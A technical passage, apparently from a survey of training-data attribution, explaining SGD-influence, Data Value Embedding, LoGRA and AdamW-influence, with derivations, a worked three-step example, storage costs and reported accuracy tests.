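3. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$.

The scoring comes before the replacement because removing an example from a step does not change how that step affects an earlier gap. In the three-step run, $u$ starts at −0.399. Multiplying it by B's gradient of −0.531 gives B's score of 0.212. Multiplying $u$ by 0.751 makes it −0.300, and multiplying that by C's gradient of 0.622 gives C's score of −0.187. Multiplying $u$ by 0.765 then makes it −0.229, and A's gradient of −0.5 gives A's score of 0.115. These scores match the earlier table and took two updates of $u$.

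The third instruction never requires the full Hessian. To find $H_t u$, the software takes the dot product of $u$ with the batch gradient, which is a single number, and differentiates it with respect to the parameters while holding $u$ fixed. Hara and colleagues note that this takes only a few lines of code. The computing time for the whole backward pass is proportional to the number of steps, the batch size and the time needed to compute one gradient, so it grows at the same rate as training time.

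A new query has a different gradient, so $u$ starts from a different vector and the pass must begin again. One pass can score every training example for its effect on the average loss over a validation set. Separate scores for each of 1,000 validation examples would need 1,000 vectors, each with its own Hessian products at every step. Data Value Embedding avoids this by storing, for each training example, a result that does not depend on the query.

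If an example appears in several epochs, the second instruction adds to its score each time. The total is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the example from the whole run, but like a sum of TSLOO values, it can be too low. If A and B were two appearances of the same example, their scores would add up to 0.327, while the true effect would be 0.46.

### Storing the run

The backward pass needs the parameters at every step, and saving them all takes far more space than saving the finished model. In *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021) trained a small image classifier whose parameters took 1.236 MB, enough for about 309,000 numbers at four bytes each. With 50,000 training images and batches of 32, an epoch had 1,563 steps. Saving the parameters at every step took 1.932 GB for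 one epoch and 38.64 GB for all 20.

By the same arithmetic, saving every step is impractical for language models. A model with 410 million parameters needs 1.64 GB for each saved step, or 16.4 TB for a run of 10,000 steps. With 7 billion parameters and 100,000 steps, the total is 2.8 PB. In 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact calculation of this kind on a model larger than the roughly 300,000-parameter model in the original paper by Hara and colleagues.

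*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) later introduced REPLAY, which reduces storage by saving only a few training states and rerunning training from them whenever the backward pass needs a missing step. The rerun must reproduce the original exactly, so the data order and all other randomness have to stay fixed. For a run of $T$ steps, the number of saved states grows as $k \log_k T$ and the number of additional training steps as $T \log_k T$, where the user chooses $k$. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, and leaving constant factors aside, REPLAY needs about 40 saved states and 40,000 additional steps. For the model with 410 million parameters, the saved parameters would take about 66 GB instead of 16.4 terabytes, but the additional computation would equal roughly four more training runs.

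### Testing the scores against actual removals

Hara and colleagues first tested their estimates on problems small enough that they could compute the true effect of every removal. They trained models to tell apart two classes in each of three datasets, using census records from Adult, posts about IBM and Mac hardware from 20Newsgroups, and images of the digits one and seven from MNIST. For each task, they drew 200 training examples and 200 validation examples at random, trained a model, and then retrained it 200 times, leaving out a different training example each time. They repeated the experiment 100 times with new random samples.

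They used logistic regression and a neural network with two layers of eight units each. For comparison, they computed Koh and Liang's influence function. The network's Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping constant of 1.0 for that model.

The table gives the average results on two measures. Kendall's tau compares the full rankings of examples by true and estimated effect. For the Jaccard index, Hara and colleagues took the ten examples with the most positive true effects and the ten with the most negative, and compared this set of 20 with the set picked the same way from the estimates. The index is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

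| Dataset and model | Tau, SGD-influence | Tau, influence function | Jaccard, SGD-influence | Jaccard, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20Newsgroups, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Adult, network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 20Newsgroups, network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
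| MNIST, network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every row. Its rankings were almost perfect for logistic regression but much less reliable for the network. A tau of 0.45 means the estimates put 72.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. On MNIST, a Jaccard index of 0.37 corresponds to finding about 11 of the 20 most important examples.

The non-convex loss may not be the only reason for the drop from logistic regression to the network. Logistic regression used batches of five and a learning rate that fell during training, whereas the network used batches of 20 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. Even the weaker results come from a tiny network trained for only 100 steps, far fewer than modern models.

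The design of the comparison also favoured SGD-influence, because it measured the true effects by replaying the same run, whereas Koh and Liang's formula estimates how the minimum of the loss would move. A low score for the formula therefore reflects this difference as well as any error in the formula's estimate.

The "true" effect in this test was the exact parameter difference multiplied by the gradient of the validation loss, so both the estimates and the values they were compared with treated that loss as linear. The experiment measured how accurately SGD-influence carries a removal through training, but not the error from the loss's curvature. In the three-step run, such a test would have missed nearly all the error.

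### Removing harmful images

The second experiment tested whether the scores could be used to improve a model. Hara and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They set aside 10,000 training images for validation, which left 50,000 for training on MNIST and 40,000 on CIFAR10. Training lasted 20 epochs, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.05. They then used the scores to estimate how removing each training image would change the average validation loss. They removed the images with the largest predicted decreases, retrained, and measured the error on 10,000 separate test images. They repeated this for 30 random splits between training and validation data.

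Removing 100 images chosen by SGD-influence lowered the test error in 25 of the 30 MNIST experiments and 26 of the 30 CIFAR10 experiments. On both datasets, the average improvement was statistically significant for removals of 10 to 100 images. The influence function also produced some significant improvements, but they were smaller. Random removal produced no significant improvement, and neither did two methods that look for unusual images without considering their effect on the model. One of those two methods tended to choose photographs with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while SGD-influence chose images with confusing shapes or backgrounds.

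Hara and colleagues also tried a shortcut that runs the backward pass through only the last epoch. It needs saved parameters from just one of the 20 epochs and about a twentieth of the computation. Models cleaned with the shortcut did about as well as those cleaned with the full calculation, and the researchers concluded that tracing one epoch is enough in practice.

This conclusion is less general than it sounds because of how they retrained the models. In one version, they left the chosen images out of all 20 epochs. In the other, which they used for their main comparison, they left the images out of only the last epoch. The shortcut estimates exactly the effect of that last-epoch removal. The full calculation also counts the images' effects from the first 19 epochs, which this retraining leaves in place, so it had little chance to do better in the main comparison.

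The shortcut also depends on every example appearing in the last epoch. If a language model is trained on each document only once, the last epoch is the entire run, so the shortcut saves nothing. Tracing only the final part of such a run would leave all earlier documents without a score. Bae, Lin and colleagues raise a similar objection for models trained in several stages, where the question may be how first-stage data affected the finished model.

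### A version that keeps only the final parameters

Suzuki and colleagues, at Sony, took the shortcut further by keeping only the final parameters and using them in place of the saved parameters at every step of the last epoch. They argued that the parameters change little during that epoch, so the gradients and Hessians at the end should be close to those at earlier steps. For their MNIST classifier, this reduced storage from 1.932 GB to 1.236 MB. Their backward pass still goes through the batches in order and updates $u$ with a Hessian product at each one.

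This approximation discards most of the differences between positions in the run. Two copies of an image in the last epoch have the same gradient, so their scores can differ only because of the learning rate and the number and content of the batches that follow. The approximation is most plausible for a model that has nearly stopped changing, which is also when the influence function is better justified.

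Suzuki and colleagues tested their version on MNIST and CIFAR10 with ten different random splits, comparing it with the last-epoch shortcut of Hara and colleagues and with random removal. Both scoring methods raised accuracy by similar amounts, while random removal did not improve it significantly. Accuracy on MNIST was highest after they removed 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set. The experiment supports using their version to clean datasets, but they did not compare the scores with the measured effects of removing individual images, so its accuracy for single examples is unknown. Sony included it in Neural Network Console, a tool for building neural networks without programming. Their version saves only storage, and each new query still needs its own backward pass.

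## Data Value Embedding: storing one vector for each training example

A service that used SGD-influence to trace thousands of users' answers to their sources would need thousands of backward passes. Data Value Embedding (DVEmb) does the heavy computation once, before any query arrives, and stores the result as one vector for each occurrence of a training example.

### Separating the example from the query

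Grouping the SGD-influence score differently puts everything about the query on the left:

$$\text{score} = \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^\top \big[\, \eta_s P_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*) \,\big].$$

Wang and colleagues define the part in brackets as the data value embedding of $z^*$ at step $s$:

$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z^*) = \eta_s P_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*).$$

The data value embedding is the vector $d_T$ from the derivation of SGD-influence, the estimated change in the final parameters when the run omits one occurrence of a training example. Once the embeddings are on disk, a new query requires one gradient computation on the finished model and one dot product with each stored vector.

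In the three-step run, A's embedding with the exact Hessian is −0.287, which gave a score of 0.115 for the original query. A second query, with label −1, has a gradient of 0.601 at the final parameter, so the same embedding gives a score of about −0.17. The negative sign means removing A would lower the loss on this query, because A pushed the model towards the opposite label.

Wang and colleagues also suggest summing the embeddings of all documents from one source to get a single vector for each publisher or data vendor. They caution that the sum may be less accurate than the individual scores, because the method relies on a first-order approximation and removing a whole source is a large change.

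Computing the embeddings is much harder than using them. Carrying each example's vector forward through every later step would take about $T^2b/2$ Hessian-vector products, or 800 million for $T = 10{,}000$ steps and $b = 16$ examples per batch. Building $P_s$ backward from the last step would handle all examples at once, but $P_s$ has as many entries as the Hessian. Wang and colleagues make the backward method practical by replacing the Hessian with a simpler approximation and then compressing the gradients.

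### The recursion

Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$. Wang and colleagues approximate the Hessian of each batch by

$$H_t \approx \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_t} g_t(z)\, g_t(z)^\top.$$

Each term is the outer product of a gradient $g$ with itself, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i g_j$. Multiplying this matrix by a vector $v$ gives $g\,(g^\top v)$, which takes only a dot product and a rescaling of $g$.

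The recursion follows from a telescoping sum. Neighbouring propagation products differ by one factor, $P_{t-1} = P_t(I - \eta_t H_t)$, and therefore

$$P_t - P_{t-1} = \eta_t P_t H_t.$$

Add up these equations from $t = s+1$ to $T-1$. On the left, everything cancels except the first and last products, and $P_{T-1} = I$ because no steps follow the last one. This leaves

$$I - P_s = \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \eta_t P_t H_t.$$

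Now replace $H_t$ with the outer products. The factor $\eta_t P_t\, g_t(z)$ is the embedding of the later example $z$, so

$$I - P_s \approx \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \mathrm{DVEmb}^{(t)}(z)\, g_t(z)^\top.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\eta_s\, g_s(z^*)$ and rearranging gives the result of Wang and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z^*) \approx \eta_s\, g_s(z^*) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \big( g_t(z)^\top g_s(z^*) \big)\, \mathrm{DVEmb}^{(t)}(z).$$

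So an example's embedding is its own update minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of all later examples. Replacing the Hessian is the only approximation in this step.

### The backward algorithm

Evaluating the double sum separately for every example would repeat most of the work. The algorithm keeps it in a running matrix $M$, which starts at zero, and visits the steps from last to first:

1. For each example $z$ in the batch, compute its embedding $\eta_t \big( g_t(z) - M g_t(z) \big)$ and save it.
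2. For each example in the batch, add $\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(t)}(z)\, g_t(z)^\top$ to $M$.

At every step, $I - M$ is the approximate propagation product, so $M$ measures how much of a parameter shift later training will cancel. Deng and colleagues write the same algorithm for batch averages, dividing each batch's addition to $M$ by the batch size.

Updating $M$ by adding $b$ outer products takes about $bp^2$ operations, whereas multiplying two general $p \times p$ matrices takes about $p^3$ by the standard method. The algorithm also needs only the saved gradients and learning rates, so it doesn't run the model again after training. The backward pass of Hara and colleagues does, and it has to load the parameters of each step. Wang and colleagues can also split the training run into segments and process them in parallel.

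### How later examples weaken an earlier one

The recursion describes how later training steps respond to the removal of $z^*$. Removing $z^*$ shifts the parameters by $\eta_s\, g_s(z^*)$, which raises the loss on a later example $z$ by about $\eta_s\, g_t(z)^\top g_s(z^*)$. Under the outer-product approximation, the gradient of $z$ grows by a fraction equal to this increase. If the loss on $z$ rises by 0.1, its gradient becomes 10% larger, so $z$ contributes 10% more to the parameter update and partly makes up for the missing example.

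Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early document about quantum computing. The document has little effect on the final model if many similar documents follow, since the model learns much the same things from them, but it keeps more of its influence if few do.

A later example with an opposing gradient weakens an earlier example's effect just as much as one with a similar gradient, because an outer product stays the same when the gradient changes sign. In the three-step run, C weakened A's effect even though the two have opposite labels. A later example leaves a shift unchanged only if its gradient is at right angles to that shift.

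The approximation also excludes negative curvature, since $v^\top g g^\top v = (g^\top v)^2$ is never negative. If the learning rate is small enough, no factor can lengthen a vector, which prevents the slow exponential growth that made many of Lee and colleagues' scores infinite. But DVEmb will miss the effect of negative curvature in the true loss when it makes two runs diverge. When DVEmb's scores show an early example's influence weakening with later training, part of the decline may come from the approximation.

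### The three-step run

With one parameter and a learning rate of 1, $M$ is a single number. The table follows the algorithm from the last step to the first.

| Example | Gradient | $M$ | Embedding | DVEmb score | Score with exact Hessian | TSLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.531 | 0 | −0.531 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.246 |
| C | 0.622 | 0.282 | 0.447 | −0.179 | −0.187 | −0.162 |
| A | −0.500 | 0.560 | −0.220 | 0.088 | 0.115 | 0.124 |

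A's embedding starts from its own update of −0.500. C's response adds 0.139 and B's adds 0.141, which leaves −0.220. The true change in the final parameter is −0.286, so the algorithm overestimates how much the later steps made up for A's absence.

This error comes from the squared gradient. At C it is 0.387, while the true second derivative is 0.235, so the algorithm keeps 61% of the shift where the exact Hessian would keep 76%. At B the two values are closer, 0.282 and 0.249. About three quarters of the gap between A's score and its TSLOO comes from replacing the Hessian, and the rest comes mostly from treating the query's loss as linear. C's score is closer to its TSLOO than it would be with the exact Hessian, because the two errors partly cancel.

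For binary logistic regression, the size of the error depends only on the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct label. The squared gradient is $(1-p)^2$ and the true second derivative is $p(1-p)$, so their ratio is $(1-p)/p$.

| Probability of the correct label | Squared gradient | True second derivative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.378 (C) | 0.387 | 0.235 | 1.65 |
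| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The approximation overstates curvature on examples the model gets badly wrong and understates it on examples the model predicts well. In a run that fits its training data closely, it would therefore underestimate how much the late steps cancel an earlier example's effect.

### Criticism of the approximation

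Wang and colleagues replace the Hessian with the sum of gradient outer products at the observed labels, which they call the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. Most machine learning researchers call this sum the empirical Fisher and use "generalised Gauss-Newton" for a different matrix.

The true Fisher matrix averages the outer products over all possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the binary case this average is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is the second derivative. The empirical Fisher keeps only the term for the label in the data and gives it full weight. The two agree on average if labels occur as often as the model predicts.

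A generalised Gauss-Newton matrix comes from splitting the loss into an inner and an outer function. It keeps the curvature of the outer function and treats the inner one as linear. The usual split takes the network's raw outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, as the inner function. Wang and colleagues take the probability $f$ of the correct label instead. For the loss $-\log f$, the Hessian of one example is

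$$H = \frac{1}{f^2} \nabla f\, \nabla f^\top - \frac{1}{f} \nabla^2 f.$$

The first term equals the gradient outer product. Data Value Embedding drops the second on the grounds that $f$ is often close to linear near the current parameters. In logistic regression, the dropped term is $(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. At $p = 0.9$, the dropped term is 0.08, while the remaining term is only 0.01.

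Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) had already rejected this split in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. In the usual split, the neglected curvature is multiplied by a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the data, so it disappears as the fit improves. Splitting at the probability $f$ makes the multiplier $1/f$, which never falls below 1. The resulting matrix meets the formal definition of a generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, but Kunstner et al. argue that it need not contain useful information about curvature.

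In least-squares regression, for example, the empirical Fisher contains the square of each prediction error, so it shrinks toward zero as the model fits the data better. The true Hessian does not shrink in this way, because it measures how steeply the loss would rise if the parameters moved away from the fit.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the two Fisher matrices coincide near a minimum, as defenders of the approximation often claim, only if the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and there is enough data for its capacity. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, in which case the individual gradients vanish but the Hessian generally does not. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good approximation either. In their logistic regression examples, the approximation worked for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy and failed for misspecified models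 with at least 85%.

This criticism applies to DVEmb with some qualifications. Kunstner and colleagues mainly studied optimisers that multiply the gradient by the inverse of the empirical Fisher, which produces very large steps when that matrix is close to zero. DVEmb never inverts the empirical Fisher. If the gradients become small, each factor approaches the identity and the later steps stop changing the embedding. The score is then the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, much as in TracIn.

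Language-model pretraining is also a more favourable case than training an image classifier for many epochs. A model that sees each document once cannot predict every next word with near certainty, and if its probabilities are roughly right, the empirical and true Fisher matrices should be similar on average. Fine-tuning repeatedly on a small dataset is closer to the case Kunstner and colleagues warn about. They were also concerned about using the empirical Fisher to study how networks learn, since a wrong conclusion may do more harm than a slow optimiser.

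Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases and note that estimating it need not take more computation. The estimate uses gradients for labels sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the observed labels. DVEmb could update $M$ with such gradients. However, training already produces the gradients DVEmb uses now, while sampled labels would require another backward pass and another set of saved gradients.

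The scale of the loss also matters, because multiplying a loss by a constant $c$ multiplies its Hessian by $c$ but its gradient outer product by $c^2$. The derivation of Wang and colleagues works for a loss that is the negative logarithm of a probability, such as the sum of the losses on all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a document. Many training programs average the loss over tokens instead. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, averaging would make the outer product 1,024 times too small relative to the Hessian, unless the program corrects for it.

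### Getting a gradient for each example

The algorithm needs the gradient of every example separately, but ordinary training computes only their sum. Running the network backward once per example would multiply the number of backward passes by the batch size. Wang and colleagues avoid the extra passes by using quantities that training already produces.

Most of a network's parameters belong to linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. If $a$ is the vector of inputs to such a layer for one example, and $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, then the gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product $a\delta^\top$. Training software computes both vectors for every example during an ordinary backward pass. As long as examples in a batch do not affect one another's outputs, the derivative of the total loss with respect to one example's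 outputs equals the derivative of that example's own loss.

Storing $a$ and $\delta$ instead of their product can also save space. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights, but the gradient from a single image depends on only 2,048 numbers. The saving is smaller for text, because each token contributes its own pair of vectors. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the pairs contain 2.1 million numbers, twice as many as the gradient.

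### Random projection

For language models, the main reduction in size comes from random projection, which multiplies a long vector by a fixed random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. With suitable scaling, the shorter vectors have roughly the same dot products as the originals, and the recursion uses the gradients only through these dot products.

A single projection matrix for the whole gradient would itself be too large. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculated that a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions would need a matrix of 128 TB. Their method, LoGRA, projects the two factors of each layer's gradient separately:

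$$a\delta^\top \;\longrightarrow\; (R_a a)(R_\delta \delta)^\top,$$

where $R_a$ and $R_\delta$ are small projection matrices. These take about 1 GB in the same example, and the software never has to build the full gradient. For text, it adds up the projected products over the tokens.

Wang and colleagues use the same technique and keep 1,024 numbers per linear layer, which corresponds to projecting each factor to 32 dimensions. At four bytes per number, a full gradient of Pythia-410M takes 1.64 GB, while the 1,024 numbers take 4 KB per layer.

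Choe and colleagues also tried a non-random projection that keeps the directions in which the layer's inputs and output derivatives were largest on average. This worked better than random projection for two small image classifiers but relatively poorly for the language model GPT-2, so they used random projection in their larger experiments.

Wang and colleagues offer no theoretical bound on the relative error from projection. An embedding is a sum of many terms that may nearly cancel, so even a small absolute error could be large relative to the embedding. Instead, they trained GPT-2 on 5% of WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, computed scores with 256, 1,024 and 2,304 numbers per layer, and compared each ranking with the one from 4,096. DVEmb's rankings agreed with the 4,096 ranking more closely than LoGRA's did. Computing the scores without projection was infeasible, so the test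 measures how stable the scores are when the projection changes but cannot detect errors that persist at 4,096.

One such error comes from the recursion. Projection makes unrelated gradients overlap slightly, and the recursion counts each overlap as a later example making up for an earlier one. In an idealised case where all later gradients are unrelated to $z^*$, its embedding should not change. After random projection to $k$ dimensions, however, each later example reduces its score on average by a fraction $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2 / k$, where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of the later gradient, so early examples would lose the most. If $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$ is 0.1, then 10,000 later examples would reduce the score to 38% of its correct value with 1,024 dimensions and to 78% with 4,096.

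The scale of the projection matters for the same reason. Doubling the projected gradients would quadruple their dot products, so the influence of early examples would fade too fast. An undamped influence function would not change, because its inverse Hessian cancels the extra scale.

### Treating the layers separately

If projection leaves 1,024 numbers for each of 100 layers, a single matrix $M$ for the whole network would still have about 10 billion entries and take 42 GB at four bytes each. Wang and colleagues instead give each layer its own matrix and ignore the interactions between layers. In this example, that leaves 100 matrices of about a million entries each. The algorithm can finish one layer before it starts the next, so it needs only 4 MB for $M$ at any time.

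They justify this by saying that interactions within a layer usually dominate in practice, and work on influence functions often makes the same simplification. But it can distort the recursion. When the loss on a later example rises, the gradient in every layer grows in response to the whole rise, while the separate calculation lets each layer respond only to the part of the rise that comes from its own parameters. Suppose two copies of a text have the same gradient, with its squared length spread evenly over 100 layers. The separate calculation would give the later copy only a hundredth of the response that the full outer-product approximation gives. This weaker response makes an early example's effect last too long, whereas the overlaps from random projection make it fade too fast.

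### The cost compared with LoGRA

Like Data Value Embedding, LoGRA stores one short vector per training example and answers queries with dot products. However, LoGRA estimates the influence function, so it must recompute the gradient of every training example at the final parameters.

The table uses the complexity formulas of Wang and colleagues and omits constant factors. The model has $p$ parameters and $L$ layers, the dataset has $n$ examples, and $\tilde{p}$ is the number of projected values per example across all layers.

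| Cost | LoGRA | DVEmb, saving gradients | DVEmb, backward algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk storage | $n\tilde{p}$ | $Tb\tilde{p}$ | $Tb\tilde{p}$ |
| GPU memory | $p$ | $p$ | $b\tilde{p}^2/L^2$ |
| Operations | $np + n\sqrt{p\tilde{p}}/L$ | $Tb\sqrt{p\tilde{p}}/L$ beyond training | $Tb\tilde{p}^2/L$ |

The term $np$ is the compute for LoGRA's second round of gradients, which is roughly another epoch of training. In a run of one epoch, $Tb$ equals $n$ and both methods store the same number of vectors. Over ten epochs, DVEmb would store ten times as many as LoGRA, one for each time an example is used. The embeddings can overwrite the gradients on disk, because the algorithm does not need a gradient after using it to update $M$.

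Wang and colleagues measured both methods on Pythia-410M, which they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. They used one A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

| Measurement | LoGRA | DVEmb |
|---|---|---|
| Disk storage | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Examples per second, computing the stored vectors | 41.6 | 667.5 |
| Peak memory, computing the stored vectors | 63.6 GB | 0.84 GB |
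| Peak memory, saving gradients during training | not needed | 64.6 GB |
| Examples per second, answering queries | 640 | 640 |
| Peak memory, answering queries | 16.31 GB | 16.31 GB |

At these speeds, preparing a million examples would take LoGRA 6.7 hours and DVEmb's backward algorithm 25 minutes. But LoGRA's time includes computing the gradients, while DVEmb's starts from gradients saved to disk during training. Saving them used as much memory as LoGRA.

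Wang and colleagues argue that saving gradients does not have to slow training. The processor can keep computing while the software transfers gradients off it, a separate process can write them to disk, and the program can collect gradients from several steps before writing. Their comparison does not include the speed of saving gradients, so it does not establish how much time DVEmb saves overall. DVEmb has the clearest advantage for developers who plan for attribution before training. Developers who saved no gradients would have to repeat the run to use it, whereas LoGRA needs only the finished model and its training data.

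Storage may be the tighter limit for large models. Choe and colleagues needed 3.5 TB to store LoGRA's vectors for one billion tokens with Llama3-8B-Instruct. They processed only a sample of text because they ran out of disk space before computing power. At the same rate, vectors for the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 would take more than 50 petabytes.

LoGRA can work on a sample of the training data because each score depends only on the training example's own gradient and a Hessian that can be estimated from a sample. DVEmb's recursion needs the gradient of every later example, even if the user wants scores for only a few. Wang and colleagues say their method would work for models with billions of parameters given enough hardware, such as eight H100 processors, but their largest experiment used a model with 410 million parameters. They also trained the language models with AdamW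 but computed the embeddings with the formula for SGD.

### Working from checkpoints alone

Wang and colleagues describe a fallback for developers who saved occasional copies of the model, called checkpoints, but not gradients. It treats all the training between two checkpoints as a single update. For each example, the software computes the gradient at the first checkpoint saved after the model trained on that example, then runs the backward algorithm on these gradients as usual.

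The fallback needs no changes to the training program, but it loses most of DVEmb's speed advantage over LoGRA because computing the gradients takes about as much work as another epoch. The gradients also come from a model that has already trained on the example, which may make them smaller than they were at the time of the update.

All examples between two checkpoints now belong to one large batch, so their order no longer affects the scores. If the final model were the only checkpoint after the start of the three-step run, A and B would both have an embedding of −0.399 and a score of 0.159, although their true values are 0.124 and 0.246. C would score −0.240, but its true value is −0.162. Closer checkpoints recover more of the order, but two copies of a text within the same interval still receive equal scores.

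## How accurate the scores are, and where the error comes from

The direct test of DVEmb compares its scores with TSLOO values measured by replaying the run. Every example needs its own replay, so researchers have done this only on small models or short runs.

### Replaying small training runs

Wang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on a tenth of MNIST, using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. They chose 100 training images at random and measured the effect of leaving each one out of the last epoch only, and also the effect of leaving it out of every epoch. They compared the effect of leaving an image out of every epoch with the sum of the image's embeddings. They used full gradients instead of random projections.

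DVEmb's scores had a high rank correlation with the replays in both versions, whether training lasted 3 epochs or 10. The influence function's scores had a very weak correlation after 3 epochs and almost none after 10. The influence function gives an image the same score in both versions of the test, so part of its failure comes from the choice of target, as in the earlier comparison by Hara and colleagues.

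For a small convolutional network trained for 10 epochs, DVEmb's Spearman correlation with the replays was 0.818 for removal from the last epoch and 0.682 for removal from all epochs. Each figure is based on only 100 images, so a different random sample could shift it by about 0.1.

The conditions of the MNIST tests favour the method. After a removal from the last epoch, errors have less than one epoch of updates to build up, and Wang and colleagues did not test removals from a single early epoch. Their language-model experiments also used AdamW, random projection and gradient clipping, which scales down batch gradients that exceed a set size, but the MNIST tests used none of these. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) reports that random projection causes a "non‑negligible loss in estimation accuracy" in DVEmb, although the paper proposes a rival method.

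For a larger network, Wang and colleagues tested DVEmb by searching for wrong labels instead of replaying training. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 1,000 CIFAR10 photographs after giving 10% of them random labels, and checked whether low scores identified the mislabelled ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DVEmb reached 0.667 and the influence function 0.654, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.054 over three runs. A method that looks only at each image's nearest neighbours reached 0.760. A method can evidently find wrong labels well without following training at all, so this test is weak evidence of how closely DVEmb estimates TSLOO.

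### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues made the most thorough study of the error so far, which included models trained with AdamW. They sorted the error into three levels.

Config-level error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that ran. The batches, their order and the learning-rate schedule are easy to match because a training log records them. The optimiser is harder, and Deng and colleagues found that it caused most of the error at this level. Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in a formula that describes the right procedure, such as treating a curve as a straight line. System-level error comes from rounding and from graphics processors that do not repeat a calculation identically. The replays contain this noise too, so a better formula cannot remove it.

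### Why the SGD derivation fails for AdamW

The batch gradient $G_t$ reaches AdamW's update only through the two running averages. At each step, the first average $m_t$ becomes $\beta_1$ times its old value plus $1-\beta_1$ times $G_t$. The second, $v_t$, follows the same rule with $\beta_2$ and with every entry of $G_t$ squared. Both constants are a little below 1. Because both averages start at zero, AdamW divides them by $1-\beta_1^{t+1}$ and $1-\beta_2^{t+1}$ to correct for the slow start, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is then

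$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t w)\,\theta_t - \eta_t \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + c},$$

where $w$ is the weight decay and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

At the first step of AdamW training, $\hat m_0$ equals the batch gradient and $\hat v_0$ equals its square, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by almost exactly $\eta_0$, up or down. Suppose an example contributes 0.1 to a batch gradient of 1.0 for some parameter. Under the SGD formula, removing the example shifts the parameter by $0.1\,\eta_0$. Under AdamW the step stays the same, because 0.9 has the same sign as 1.0. The removal can affect the parameter only at later steps, through the running averages.

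Deng and colleagues derive a replacement called AdamW-influence. As in the derivation of SGD-influence, they reduce the weight of $z^*$ at step $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and take derivatives at $\varepsilon = 0$. They make the change in the gradient, before it enters the averages, and follow three derivatives: $d_t$ for the parameters, $\dot m_t$ for the first average and $\dot v_t$ for the second. With $g$ for the gradient of $z^*$ at step $s$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the averages start to change by

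$$\dot m_s = -(1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad \dot v_s = -2(1-\beta_2)\, G_s \odot g.$$

At later steps the batch gradient changes only because the parameters have moved, so its derivative is $H_t d_t$:

$$\dot m_t = \beta_1 \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) H_t d_t, \qquad \dot v_t = \beta_2 \dot v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, G_t \odot H_t d_t.$$

Differentiating the update itself completes the recursion:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t w)\, d_t - \eta_t \left[ \frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c} - \frac{\hat m_t \odot \dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c)^2} \right],$$

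where the dotted hats are the derivatives of the corrected averages. At the first step of training, the two terms in the brackets cancel except for the effect of $c$, which agrees with the example above. Anyone implementing the method should follow the algorithm Deng and colleagues give, because their separate equation for the first shift omits the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$.

As in DVEmb, gradient outer products replace the Hessian and one backward pass covers every example. The running matrix now has three blocks instead of one, so the pass needs about three times the memory and computation, but the vector stored for each example does not get longer. Random projection no longer works, because AdamW divides each parameter's average by a different number and projection mixes the parameters. Deng and colleagues instead use only a random subset of the parameters. For the language models,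 they averaged the scores from ten such subsets.

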